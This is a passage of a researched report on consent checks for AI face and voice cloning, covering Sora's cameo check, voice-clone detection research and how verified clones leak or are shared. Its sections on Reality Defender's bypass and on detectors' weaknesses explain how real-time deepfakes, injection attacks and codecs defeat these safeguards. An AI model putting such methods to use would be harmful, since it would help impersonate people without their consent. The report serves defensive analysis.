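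Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network* and the blog post *Pandora's Box Has Been OpenAIed* (2025) both describe the check from the user's side. It took about 30 seconds and worked as follows:

1. The user made a recording in the app. This was meant to exclude people who had only a file, such as an interview from a video site.
2. The user looked left, right, up and down as instructed. A photo held up to the camera would fail, because turning a flat picture does not reveal the side of a face. An old video would fail unless its subject happened to make the same movements in the same order.
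3. The user read a few numbers aloud. Numbers chosen at that moment act as a challenge phrase. They also exclude a silent video with someone else talking over it, provided that the software compares the lips with the sound.
4. OpenAI built the likeness from this recording. The user could not pass the check with their own face and then submit footage of another person.

The numbers were a reasonable way to check that a recording was fresh. Three numbers between 10 and 99, for example, can form 729,000 sequences, and people can read them easily in a noisy room. But they are a poor record of consent, because a person reciting "41, 17, 86" doesn't mention being copied, whereas a HeyGen user says aloud that they allow the company to make an avatar. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) nevertheless understood the numbers as OpenAI's way of confirming that a person had opted in. That is fair if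 the person has installed Sora and knows what a cameo is, because the surrounding screens make clear what they are agreeing to.

The recording's prompts tested whether a live person was in front of the camera. They could not verify the user's identity, which OpenAI gave as the recording's purpose in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), because the app had no earlier picture of the user for comparison. Sora accepted any face that turned and spoke on request as the account owner's.

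### Reality Defender's test

The American company Reality Defender bypassed Sora 2's identity check within 24 hours of the launch. In *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours*, its chief executive, Ben Colman, explains that the company's researchers collected public footage of chief executives and entertainers from earnings calls and media interviews. They used it to imitate each person's face and voice in real time, so that the false face moved as the researcher moved. This let them provide the head movements and numbers that the check required. According to Colman, the check also required a spoken assurance that the user was not impersonating anyone, which Sora accepted, and every attempt succeeded.

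Reality Defender sells deepfake detection software, and Colman's article ends with an invitation to try it. The company also did not publish how many attempts it made, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Colman refers to multiple identities, which means at least two. If Sora had let through only one such fake in ten, the chance of two successes in two attempts would have been one in a hundred. If Colman reported all the attempts, the test is still good evidence that the check was weak against this kind of attack, but it gives little indication of whether Sora would have stopped one fake in five or one in fifty.

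The article's other main claim, that platforms should buy detection from specialists, is less well supported. Colman reports that Reality Defender's own detector flagged all the fakes with over 95% confidence, but gives no results for genuine cameo recordings. A detector that flagged every recording would have done just as well on the fakes, but it would have locked out all of Sora's users.

OpenAI did not dispute the result. A spokesperson told TIME by email that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" to get around the protections (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*). The spokesperson added that OpenAI was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse. Colman told TIME that the tools were off the shelf and that "any smart 10th grader" could work out how to use them.

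Both descriptions serve the interests of the people who gave them. Reality Defender's staff work with deepfakes every day, so their speed isn't evidence of what a teenager could do. But a check that has to protect famous people must also withstand more skilled attackers, and a company that can spend a day on the attack is not an unusual opponent.

In Sora, a successful fake of a celebrity was more useful than a fake of the shopkeeper. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes measures to block depictions of public figures, except those who used the cameo feature. The exception was necessary because celebrities might want cameos, but it meant that passing the check could lift a block that would otherwise have applied. Consulting a list of famous faces during the check might have caught some of Reality Defender's fakes, just as a blocked-voice list can catch a synthetic consent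 statement. Colman says that Sora failed to connect the fake faces with the protected people it had on file.

Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, suggested to TIME that platforms ask users to sign in with verified identification. Someone using another person's face would then also need that person's documents, and investigators could trace misuse to a name. Heiding acknowledged that users would lose their anonymity. That seems a lot to give up for an app that most people used to make silly videos of themselves.

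### In front of the camera and behind it

A fake can reach a face check in two ways. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a false object, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video on a screen. An injection attack bypasses the camera.

A camera pointed at a screen may pick up glare, the pattern of the screen's pixels, the edge of the device, or the flatness of the image, all of which a liveness check can look for. An injected video has none of these flaws because nobody filmed a screen. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* reports that Kévin Carta, director of the French testing laboratory CLR Labs, thinks the best liveness checks now recognise screens easily, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. A service that gets better at catching presentation attacks may therefore see more injection attacks.

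D-ID's webcam-only rule has the same limit as Hugging Face's microphone-only rule, since software can simulate a webcam. Colman does not say how Reality Defender's imitations reached Sora, so it is unclear whether checking the phone and its camera would have stopped them.

Prompted movements were designed to catch fakes that cannot react. A check might ask for three head movements, each picked at random from left, right, up and down. There are 4³, or 64, possible sequences, so a video made beforehand has a one-in-64 chance of showing the right one. With five movements, the chance falls to one in 1,024. The designer can make the check as strict as necessary by adding movements, but this annoys honest users.

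This arithmetic no longer helps once a fake can respond in real time. The person controlling it follows the instructions and the false face copies each movement, whether there are three or 30. The same applies to spoken numbers if the voice is also a live imitation. A prompt then helps only if it makes the fake look wrong, for example by distorting the face at a wide angle, and the software detects the flaw. The service therefore has to judge whether the picture is real, which is much less certain than checking the response and gets harder as video generators improve.

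Tellier and Desmonts (2026) report in *KYC*, an article for the French security company Synacktiv, that AI-generated video passed a commercial age check that required head movements. The age check has a different purpose from a consent check but uses similar prompts.

### What the liveness standards test

Vendors of face checks often advertise that a laboratory has tested their product against a standard, and the two main standards cover different attacks. ID Tech's *New Standard Introduced for Assessing Biometric Injection Attacks* describes ISO/IEC 30107-3 as the long-established benchmark for presentation attacks. Testers present photos, masks and screens to the system and measure the share it accepts as real people, called the attack presentation classification error rate. The equivalent measure for ordinary impostors is the false acceptance rate.

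The standard calls for a separate rate for each type of fake because a combined rate can hide a weakness to one type. If testers present 90 printed photos and ten masks, and the system rejects all the photos but accepts five of the masks, its combined acceptance rate is only 5%, even though it accepted half the masks.

A good result under ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not show whether a product can detect injection attacks. To address this gap, the European standards body CEN approved CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), in October 2024. This technical specification covers how to plan and run tests with injected material. It has an initial life of three years, after which it may become a full European standard. The 2026 edition also requires testers to confirm that the system still recognises legitimate users, and it explicitly leaves presentation attacks to the ISO standard.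 A vendor needs both tests to support a general claim that its product stops deepfakes. Work on a worldwide equivalent started later, and ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a first working draft in April 2025.

The best recent independent results come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security ran at a test facility in Maryland. Part of it measured how well commercial products detect presentation attacks on face checks. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* counts 18 products, six active and 12 passive. An active product requires the person to do something, as Sora did, while a passive one only analyses the picture.

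The products varied widely. Only one of the 18, an active system from Identy.io, accepted no attacks, according to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). Only one of the 12 passive products met all of the department's minimum requirements, according to its maker, Paravision (2026). Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 products met all the minimum requirements in the part of the rally that matched selfies to identity documents. Commercial software is evidently much better at deciding whether two pictures show the same person than whether a live person is in front of the camera. This is a problem for consent gates because a good fake of the shopkeeper should pass the comparison, so only the liveness check can stop it.

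The two winners' announcements are hard to reconcile. Paravision also claims to have outperformed the best active system in security, although Identy.io's active system let no attacks through. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* names a third company, Idemia, as the leader of the active group. Presumably the rankings combine several measures, such as how many genuine people a product turned away. A product that rejected everyone would let no attacks through, so that result is not enough on its own. A product that stops every attack in a test may also still let some through in use.

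Another company, Aware, entered one active and one passive product. The active product stopped all the attacks in classes A and B, and the passive product stopped all those in class C, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. In tests of this kind, the later classes usually contain fakes that take more skill or money to make. If that was true here, the passive product stopped the most demanding fakes but must have missed at least one easier one, because only Identy.io's product stopped every attack. The fakes that are hardest to make are apparently not always the hardest to detect, and a service might do well to use both kinds of check.

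The government ran these tests but gave the products aliases, and much of the publicity comes from companies that were pleased with their results. The tests covered only presentation attacks, so they don't show how well any of the 18 products would have handled an injected imitation that turns its head on request.

### Sora's second route

Sora's launch rules made the cameo check important by blocking other ways to use a real person's likeness, but OpenAI later allowed one of them. By 23 March 2026, when it published *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload photos of other people and turn them into videos after attesting that those people had consented. OpenAI presented this as a way to make videos of family and friends. The cameo feature, by then renamed "characters", remained available.

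This put a live video check and self-attestation in the same product. In October 2025, Sora would have rejected the stranger's photo of the shopkeeper, and the stranger would have needed a moving, talking imitation to pass the cameo check. In March 2026, the stranger could upload the photo and tick a box. Anyone who only wanted a video with the shopkeeper's face in it could now avoid the live check, however well it worked.

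The photo route gave a stranger less than a cameo did. A photo contains no voice, so the cameo check still protected a person's voice. A cameo was also a reusable likeness that its owner could share, and OpenAI continued to block depictions of public figures who had not made one. OpenAI limited content more strictly in videos based on photos of people than in videos using characters, and more strictly still if the people looked young. It also watermarked the photo-based videos whenever users shared them.

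Content limits are a sensible response to weak evidence of consent. A service that can't know whether the shopkeeper agreed can at least refuse to show the shopkeeper naked or committing a crime. But these limits protect only against harms OpenAI anticipated. A video of the shopkeeper apologising for selling spoiled food might pass a filter and still ruin the business. Only the shopkeeper could tell OpenAI that the video was unwelcome. OpenAI promised automatic notice of new videos only to people with characters, so someone who had never used Sora would have to come across the video by chance.

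The change probably mattered more for ordinary misuse than Reality Defender's bypass did. Few people who want to embarrass a classmate or a former partner will set up a real-time imitation, but nearly all of them have a photo of that person. The cameo check was well suited to stopping them, but the photo route let them avoid it. OpenAI could defend the change with the usual argument for self-attestation, which is that most users with photos of their friends mean no harm and that asking each friend to record a video would spoil the fun. That is true, but it was equally true at launch, when OpenAI chose the stricter rule.

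### Sora's closure and YouTube's avatars

The two routes coexisted only briefly. On 24 March 2026, the day after OpenAI's post, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company would close Sora to save computing power and focus on other products. Nothing in those reasons suggests that the bypass played a part. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April, and the service for outside developers was due to end on 24 September.

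In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported on plans to bring Sora back. A Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, describes talks about handing it to a start-up founded by the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox executive. The start-up would sell tools to film-makers, but the two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model itself. Film companies usually have contracts with their actors, so a revived Sora might rely more on those contracts than on selfies to confirm consent.

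In 2026 YouTube began offering avatars that put a user's face and voice into AI-generated videos, with a check that closely resembles the cameo one. To make an avatar, the user must take a "live selfie", in which they follow prompts to perform an action, bring their face back to the centre and record their voice. No other people or pictures of faces may appear in the background. The user must be at least 18 and own an existing channel. YouTube labels every video made with an avatar as AI-generated.

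The main difference from Sora is that only the account's owner can use the avatar. This prevents friends from misusing an honestly made avatar, but it doesn't protect someone whose face an impostor has used to pass the check, because YouTube would then treat the impostor as the owner. A fake that can respond to instructions could also defeat the live selfie, as it could Sora's prompts.

YouTube's likeness detection, which searches for fakes of enrolled creators, might help one of them find an impostor's avatar video. It would not help the shopkeeper, because YouTube immediately discards the data for any face that doesn't match an enrolled creator. Discarding the data is the right choice for privacy, but it leaves people who have never enrolled dependent on the live selfie.

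## Detecting cloned voices: research from 2015 to 2026

A consent gate that receives only audio can't stop an attack that uses synthetic speech unless its software can tell a clone from a person speaking. Speech researchers began working on this problem before the first consent gates appeared, and they publish error rates, which cloning services rarely do.

### How often a voice comparison accepts a clone

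Hong and colleagues found that a speaker verifier accepted between 43% and 83% of speech cloned from the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers. They trained three free cloning tools on 20 minutes of speech from each person, then had each tool produce another 20 minutes in that person's voice. They set the verifier, an ECAPA-TDNN network, to accept only one ordinary impostor in 10,000.

| Cloning tool | How it makes speech | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the target |
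|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | From typed text | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | From typed text | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | By converting another person's speech | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Two real recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8 on this scale, so the average Bert-VITS2 clone falls within the normal range for the genuine speaker.

Hong and colleagues describe the verification systems they bypassed as commercial, but they trained this verifier themselves, so the rates may be different for a vendor's product. Twenty minutes is also more speech than most private people have online. The evidence for much shorter samples is only suggestive. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on detecting fake audio, describes clones made from as little as one sentence, all of which scored above 0.70 on a different verifier, ERes2NetV2. The paper uses these scores to show that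 the clones were good enough to test detectors with. These scores would be less impressive if the researchers had discarded weaker clones first.

A third test is closer to how a blocked-voice list works, because the software had to pick the right person out of many. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) used Irodori-TTS, which copies a voice without any training on it, to make 720 clips imitating 120 voice actors. Plain voiceprint comparison traced 67.5% of the clips to the right actor, but for about 22% the closest match was somebody else.

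A list that relied on this comparison would therefore miss about a third of such clones, though many of the missed clones would probably also fail a consent gate's comparison with a real recording of the target.

### ASVspoof

A service needs a separate detector to tell whether a person or a machine produced a recording, and the main public tests of detectors are the ASVspoof challenges. The organisers supply labelled real and fake recordings for training, and teams then score new recordings without knowing which are fake. The first challenge, in 2015, covered synthetic speech, the 2017 challenge covered replay attacks, and the 2019 challenge covered both. In 2021 the organisers added the effects of phone lines and of the compression that websites apply to audio.

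The fifth edition, in 2024, was much harder. Earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in studio conditions. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of audiobook readings by almost 2,000 people, recorded in their own rooms with their own microphones. Audiobook reading is a narrow kind of speech for most purposes, but it suits consent gates fairly well because applicants also read from a text.

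Outside contributors cloned the speakers' voices, tested the clones on stand-in detectors and adjusted their tools to evade detection better. The organisers then filtered some of the clones to mislead detectors or raise their scores in voice comparisons. The main test had 138,688 real recordings and 542,086 fake ones, made with 16 kinds of attack that were absent from the training data.

Two detectors that had done well in earlier years now had equal error rates of 29% and 36%, meaning they wrongly flagged that share of real recordings and missed the same share of fakes. The best team using only the supplied training data reached 8.6%. Teams in the open category could start from large speech models already trained on other recordings, and the best of them reached 2.6%.

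Older cloning tools were sometimes harder to detect than newer ones. For teams restricted to the supplied data, the hardest attack to detect came from MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech. For teams in the open category, MaryTTS was among the easiest, and the hardest was YourTTS, a free tool that copies a voice from a short sample.

These rates overstate the detectors' performance in one respect, because the organisers calculate the best threshold afterwards, when they know which recordings are fake. A cloning service has to choose its threshold in advance. The organisers also tested the entries with a threshold fixed beforehand, and the winning open entry accepted every recording, real or fake, because its scores were between 0 and 1 and the threshold was about −0.64.

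The later analysis *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) shows that rescaling the winner's scores with a simple formula largely solves this problem. The detector could already separate real speech from fake, but a vendor that installed it with an unsuitable threshold would have had a liveness check that stopped nobody.

### Unfamiliar generators and compressed audio

A more persistent problem appeared when Wang and colleagues tested four of the five best open entries on recordings from other sources. They used 3,000 real and 3,000 fake clips from each source, including a collection of recordings of celebrities and politicians taken from social media and video sites.

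| Source of the recordings | Lowest equal error rate of the four | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic speech | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone transmission | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed online audio | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Social media and video sites | 6.9% | 14.7% |

The oddest result is that the detectors made about three times as many mistakes on synthetic speech from 2015 as on the clones of 2024, even though synthesis was far cruder in 2015. They had evidently learned traces specific to their training data more than any general difference between human and synthetic speech.

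Hong and colleagues found a larger drop in performance. Their detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three tools it had trained on and 24.84% on speech from eight other generators. The second test had only 326 clips, and its error rate corresponds to wrongly flagging 39 of the 157 real ones. The true rate could easily be several points higher or lower, but it would still be far above 0.83%.

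A change of language had a smaller effect. The same detector, trained on Mandarin, had error rates of 3.5% and 4.6% on two English collections. Background noise raised its error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, but adding distortions to the training recordings brought that down to 2.55%. Developers can easily simulate background noise for training, but they can't train a detector on the output of generators that other companies haven't released yet.

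Compression can also complicate detection by leaving the same traces in a genuine voice message as in a clone. A codec is software that shrinks audio for storage or transmission and then rebuilds it. In a neural codec, one neural network reduces speech to a short series of codes and another, the decoder, turns them back into sound. Many recent cloning tools generate such codes from text and use the same kind of decoder to produce the speech.

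Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, ran real and fake recordings through seven neural codecs and several ordinary ones. One detector, XLS-R-SLS, had an equal error rate of 0.24% on the original ASVspoof 2019 recordings. Ordinary compression raised the rate to 7.33% at a low bitrate but made no difference at a high one. Among the neural codecs, WavTokenizer raised it to 18.59%, SNAC to 13.30% and DAC to only 0.52%.

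The worst results came from detectors trained on real speech that had been run through a neural codec and labelled as fake. Developers often use this method to prepare detectors for modern clones because training data from commercial generators is hard to get. One such detector had an error rate of 1% on the original recordings in another collection, but an average of 51% after neural compression, which is no better than guessing. Abdullah and colleagues found that these detectors often classified compressed real speech as fake. A consent gate that used one might reject honest applicants because of the app or headset they spoke through.

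Two studies offer partial remedies. Abdullah and colleagues trained a detector on pairs of original and compressed recordings so that it would treat both alike. Its average error rate on neural codecs was 12.8%, against 28.7% for the existing detectors. Xu added measurements of what remains in a recording after software removes the voice (*What Survives the Codec Shift*, 2026). This cut the equal error rate on codecs absent from training by 60.9% relative to the best existing system that Xu retrained.

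### Signs of a loudspeaker

A replay attack uses real speech, so a detector has to look for signs of playback. A small loudspeaker has weak bass, reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, and distorts when it is loud. Playback also adds a second room's echo to the echo already in the recording. A third sign is missing breath noise. When a person says "p" or "b" close to a microphone, a puff of air hits it and makes a low thump. A loudspeaker reproduces the sound of the consonant but produces hardly any puff.

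Ordinary phones and browsers obscure all of these signs. To make calls easier to follow, their software often suppresses background noise, reduces echo and evens out the volume. The noise filter may remove the thump of a consonant along with the rumble of traffic. A traditional phone line carries little sound below 300 hertz, where much of the breath noise and missing bass would show. People also hold their phones at different distances, and at arm's length the puff of air never reaches the microphone. A person speaking live in a tiled storeroom could easily look more like a recording than speech played through a good loudspeaker in a quiet bedroom.

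Less public evidence exists on detecting replayed audio than on detecting synthetic speech. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that detectors showed potential for catching replays in real rooms, but performed poorly when those rooms differed from the simulated ones used to generate much of the data. ASVspoof 5 had no replay task, and its telephone test fed synthetic speech directly into the line. Its results therefore apply better to an uploaded or injected clone than to one played into a microphone, as in the Proof News test. Playback gives a detector more signs to look for, but it may also hide the faint traces left by the generator.

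### Whispering, singing and foreign words

Another approach is to ask the speaker for something that a cloning tool does badly. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) proposed this for phone calls from impostors who use real-time voice conversion, which turns their speech into the target's voice within about a second. Yasur and colleagues point out that asking such a caller to read a text aloud achieves nothing, because the software converts the reading too. The same applies to a text that changes while the person is speaking.

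"Deepfake CAPTCHA: A Method for Preventing Fake Calls" (2023) describes a system that asks the caller to do something outside the range of normal speech, then checks the response for distortion. It detected fakes with 91% to 100% accuracy depending on the task, compared with 71% without a task.

A year later, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, ran a larger trial. They recorded 100 people doing 20 different tasks, mostly while reading short sentences, and used the converter FreeVC to turn each person's recordings into the voices of the 99 others. This gave them 18,600 real recordings and 1.6 million fakes. Software then gave each recording a degradation score between 0 and 1:

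$$M = \frac{1}{3}\left[(1-C) + W + \left(1-\frac{R}{5}\right)\right]$$

*C* is 1 if the software classifies the speaker's task as done and 0 if not. *W* measures how much of the requested text was lost, and *R* estimates how natural the speech sounds, on a scale up to 5. A failed task, garbled words and unnatural sound all raise the score.

The results below show how well this score separated fakes from real recordings. A result of 92, for example, means a randomly chosen fake had a 92% chance of scoring worse than a randomly chosen real recording. Guessing would give 50.

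| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Clap while speaking | 51 |
| Read normally | 56 |
| Hold the nose | 63 |
| Sing | 70 |
| Speak in a high pitch | 86 |
| Whisper | 92 |
| Cup a hand over the mouth | 97 |
| Say foreign words | 97 |
| Speak while instrumental music plays | 98 |

Reading aloud normally, which almost every consent gate asks for, was close to useless for detecting cloned voices. Whispering worked much better, partly because the converted recording often no longer passed as a whisper. Voice conversion badly garbled foreign words. Singing scored exactly 70, the cut-off at which Mittal and colleagues discarded a task. Holding the nose also had a practical problem, because human checkers judged that only 43% of the genuine participants had done it properly.

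Mittal and colleagues also list a sudden interruption as a possible task, because an automated voice may fail to stop on command, but they did not test it. An interruption might expose a recording or a script fed to a text-to-speech tool, but it should do little against voice conversion, because a person is listening and can stop when told to.

Such tasks may not work for long. Six of the nine tasks that Yasur and colleagues had proposed were ineffective against FreeVC. Mittal and colleagues attribute the converter's failures partly to limited variety in its training data, such as too few high-pitched voices, and developers can add more varied recordings. Both trials are old for this technology, so a 2024 score for whispering is weak evidence about the converters of December 2026.

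Mittal and colleagues deliberately did not check whose voice it was, because they wanted a test that would work for unknown callers. A consent gate needs that check. If it tested only for a convincing whisper, a stranger could switch off the voice converter and whisper in their own voice. Yasur and colleagues therefore compare the caller's identity before and during the task. But whispering removes the pitch of the voice, which makes that comparison harder for genuine speakers too. Asking for foreign words seems to suit consent gates better, since the speaker keeps their normal voice.

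Both trials rest on the assumption that an impostor has to respond at once. But a gate that accepts an uploaded file, or allows 15 minutes for the reading, gives an attacker time to generate many versions and choose the best.

### How well people can tell

Some services have staff review cases when the software is unsure. ElevenLabs offered manual verification to users who failed its voice captcha, and Synthesia has moderators review consent videos. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested how well people detect cloned voices by ear. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs' instant product, the kind Carpenter probably used for the Biden robocall, and recruited 604 listeners.

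About half the listeners judged whether two clips were of the same person, without being told that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener answered "same person" only 11% of the time. So a reviewer who compares a consent recording with a sample should catch most ordinary impostors but accept most clones.

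The other listeners knew that some clips were artificial and had to pick them out. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Guessing would have given 50%, and about one listener in five did no better than that on the clones. Earlier studies, which used less advanced cloning tools, had found accuracies between 70% and 80%.

More recent research doesn't suggest that people detect cloned voices much better. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes a study in which clones sounded as realistic as human recordings. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people classified voices significantly better than chance, though they could still have made many mistakes.

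Consent statements are especially hard to judge by ear because they are short and scripted. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to prolong the conversation. A reviewer could do the same on a call with the applicant, but this takes far more staff time than listening to a file.

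On a difficult selection of recordings from the *PITCH* trial, people working with software were more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the software alone. People alone were right 72.6% of the time, and the software alone 87.7%. Accuracy was 79.4% when people saw the software's verdict, and 84.5% when the software's verdict was used whenever the person was unsure.

### When fraud is rare

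When fraud is rare, even a good detector, like a blocked-voice list, can flag more honest people than impostors. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for voice clones and 1% of them, or 100, are impostors using cloned speech. The service uses one of the better ASVspoof 5 detectors, which had a measured equal error rate of 3.3% on that challenge's recordings and 13.4% on the clips from social media and video sites.

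| | Error rate of 3.3% | Error rate of 13.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors flagged, out of 100 | 97 | 87 |
| Honest applicants flagged, out of 9,900 | 327 | 1,327 |
| Honest share of everyone flagged | 77% | 94% |

At the lower error rate, the detector catches nearly every impostor, but more than three in four of the people it flags are honest. At the higher rate, it flags about 15 honest people for every impostor.

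In general, if π is the share of applicants who are impostors and *e* is the equal error rate, the honest share of those flagged is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,e}{(1-\pi)\,e + \pi\,(1-e)}$$

This is exactly one half when π equals *e*. When impostors are a smaller share of applicants than the detector's equal error rate, most of the people it flags are honest. The ASVspoof 5 organisers assumed that 5% of recordings would be fake, and at that level the 3.3% detector would flag more impostors than honest people. The share of impostors among a cloning service's applicants is unknown outside the companies, and it may differ greatly between a free product and one that costs $99 a month.

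The service could set a more lenient threshold, which would flag fewer honest people but miss more clones, or it could have its staff listen to everyone flagged. If the staff did as well as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study, they would reject 59 of the 97 flagged impostors in the first column and let 38 through, so 41 of the 100 impostors would get their clones instead of three. They would clear 220 of the 327 flagged honest applicants, about two-thirds, and reject 107.

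Staff might do better with training, or worse because the detector has passed them the most confusing recordings. The service could instead ask for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's hearing, such as a signed agreement and an identity document, but it would have to ask 424 people for it in order to stop 97.

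## How a verified voice or face reaches someone else

A consent gate usually runs only once, when someone makes the clone, so even a perfect detector would protect the person only at that moment. Suppose a shopkeeper passes the check honestly and uses the clone to record phone messages for the shop. A nephew who knows the password, or a thief who has bought the account, can then type any text and have the shopkeeper's voice read it.

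ElevenLabs' *Who has access to my voices?* says that a voice is available only through its creator's account unless the creator shares it, so the clone is about as secure as the account.

### Lent, leaked and stolen access

ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026) forbid users from sharing their login details and require them to report unauthorized access. The company can't easily enforce this in a household or small shop, where several people may use one computer. No case of a clone misused through a shared password seems to have become public, though the people involved may prefer to settle such cases privately.

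Software developers use an access key, a long string of characters that lets a program send requests through their account. Anyone who copies the key can do the same. For its *Exposure Report*, the security company Wiz scanned leading AI companies and found that about 65% had leaked keys or similar secrets on the code-sharing site GitHub. ElevenLabs had leaked a high-level key in a plain-text settings file, and the leak was fixed promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz doesn't specify which voices the key gave access to, and it reports no misuse.

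Criminals also sell accounts. After the 4chan scandal of January 2023, ElevenLabs limited custom voices to paying users, whose card details could identify them. Recorded Future's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023), a study of criminal forums, found that this made some criminals nervous, but that more of them began advertising compromised paid accounts. The name and card number on a stolen account are the victim's. Buyers mostly seem to have wanted these accounts to clone new voices under another person's name, rather than to use clones already in them.

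The trade has grown since. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026), who works for the login company Okta, examined data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers and that somebody posted on Telegram in August 2026. The data included thousands of working session tokens for technology and AI services. These are small files that keep a browser logged in, so a thief who copies one skips both the login page and any code sent to the owner's phone. Kirk describes thieves who want cheap computing and gives no example involving a voice clone. Someone who wants the shopkeeper's voice in particular is more likely to be a former partner or employee than a stranger buying accounts in bulk.

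### Sharing on purpose

Honest users often want to share the clone with someone else. ElevenLabs and the video service Synthesia set different limits on sharing. ElevenLabs' *How do I share a voice?* and Diaz-Gomes's *How do I share custom avatars and voices?* describe these limits.

| Who gets access | ElevenLabs professional clone | ElevenLabs instant clone | Synthesia avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
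| A colleague in the same workspace | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the Team and Enterprise plans |
| Someone outside the workspace | Yes, through a link | No | Only through Synthesia's staff |
| Every customer | Yes, if the owner publishes it and staff approve | No | No |

ElevenLabs sensibly puts the tightest sharing limits on the clones it verifies least. But those limits cover only the clone itself, so a user who ticked a box to clone a shopkeeper's voice can't share the instant clone with a stranger but can still send the stranger audio generated with it.

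ElevenLabs does not allow customers to make a professional clone of another person's voice, even with that person's consent, according to its *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*. The speaker has to make the clone in their own account, pass the check there, and then send the customer a link. The speaker keeps control of the original, but anyone with the link can add the voice to their own account, so a recipient can share the voice by forwarding the link. What appears to be an earlier version of ElevenLabs' sharing page describes an option to restrict a link to listed email addresses. Owners who want that restriction now have to add the recipients to their workspace.

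Sharing links also let people use a voice in other companies' products. *ElevenLabs voice integration*, a help page for the video editor Revid, tells users to paste in a sharing link, and the voice then works like any other in the editor. The shopkeeper would then rely on the security of two accounts. Only the companies' rules are public, and there is no known case of someone misusing a forwarded link.

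Workspaces raise a harder problem, because an employer usually controls them. At Synthesia, only the person who created an avatar can share it, and they must share the face and the voice separately. If they share an avatar made from a photo, colleagues can put it in new clothes and settings. But Synthesia explains in *Who has access to my custom avatar* that if the creator is removed from the workspace, the avatar stays there under the administrator's control. If the creator asks Synthesia to delete it, the company passes the request to the administrator.

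Diaz-Gomes, in *Avatar Policy Foundation*, a guide for Synthesia's customers, adds that colleagues who already had access can keep making new videos. The guide also promises that avatar owners can have their data deleted at any time, which seems to conflict with sending a former employee back to the employer. Synthesia makes the employer responsible for having the person's consent "where required". An employee who left on bad terms would therefore have to ask their former employer to stop using their face. No such dispute seems to have become public.

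Synthesia's *Workspace settings* include an option, on by default for large customers, to request an avatar from someone who has no account. That person passes the consent check but presumably has no page to see or stop what colleagues make with it.

While it was available, OpenAI's Sora app gave people more control over their likeness. Someone who had passed its cameo check chose who could use the cameo and could withdraw permission at any time. According to OpenAI, they could also see and delete any video they appeared in, including other users' unpublished drafts.

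### Selling a voice or face to strangers

A person can also offer a clone to everyone. In ElevenLabs' marketplace, the Voice Library, owners publish professional clones of their own voices and may earn money when paying customers use them. Customers on the free plan can use the voices too, but the owner earns nothing from that. The *Voice Library Addendum* (2026) excludes residents of Illinois, presumably because that state lets individuals sue companies over biometric data.

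The owner decides whether to publish the voice but has little control over each use. An optional setting, Live Moderation, checks customers' text for prohibited categories. If the owner turns it on later, it applies only to customers who add the voice after that. According to an undated guide from Voice123, a site where clients hire voice actors, owners can't block a particular brand or a whole category of use, such as advertising.

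HeyGen offers something similar for faces. According to its guide *Community Avatars* (2025), a user publishes an avatar by agreeing to terms in a pop-up window, and HeyGen's staff then review it. The pop-up appears in the account that holds the avatar, but the person who agrees may not be the person the avatar depicts, because HeyGen lets people record their consent videos on their own phones. The guide does not mention asking the person depicted again.

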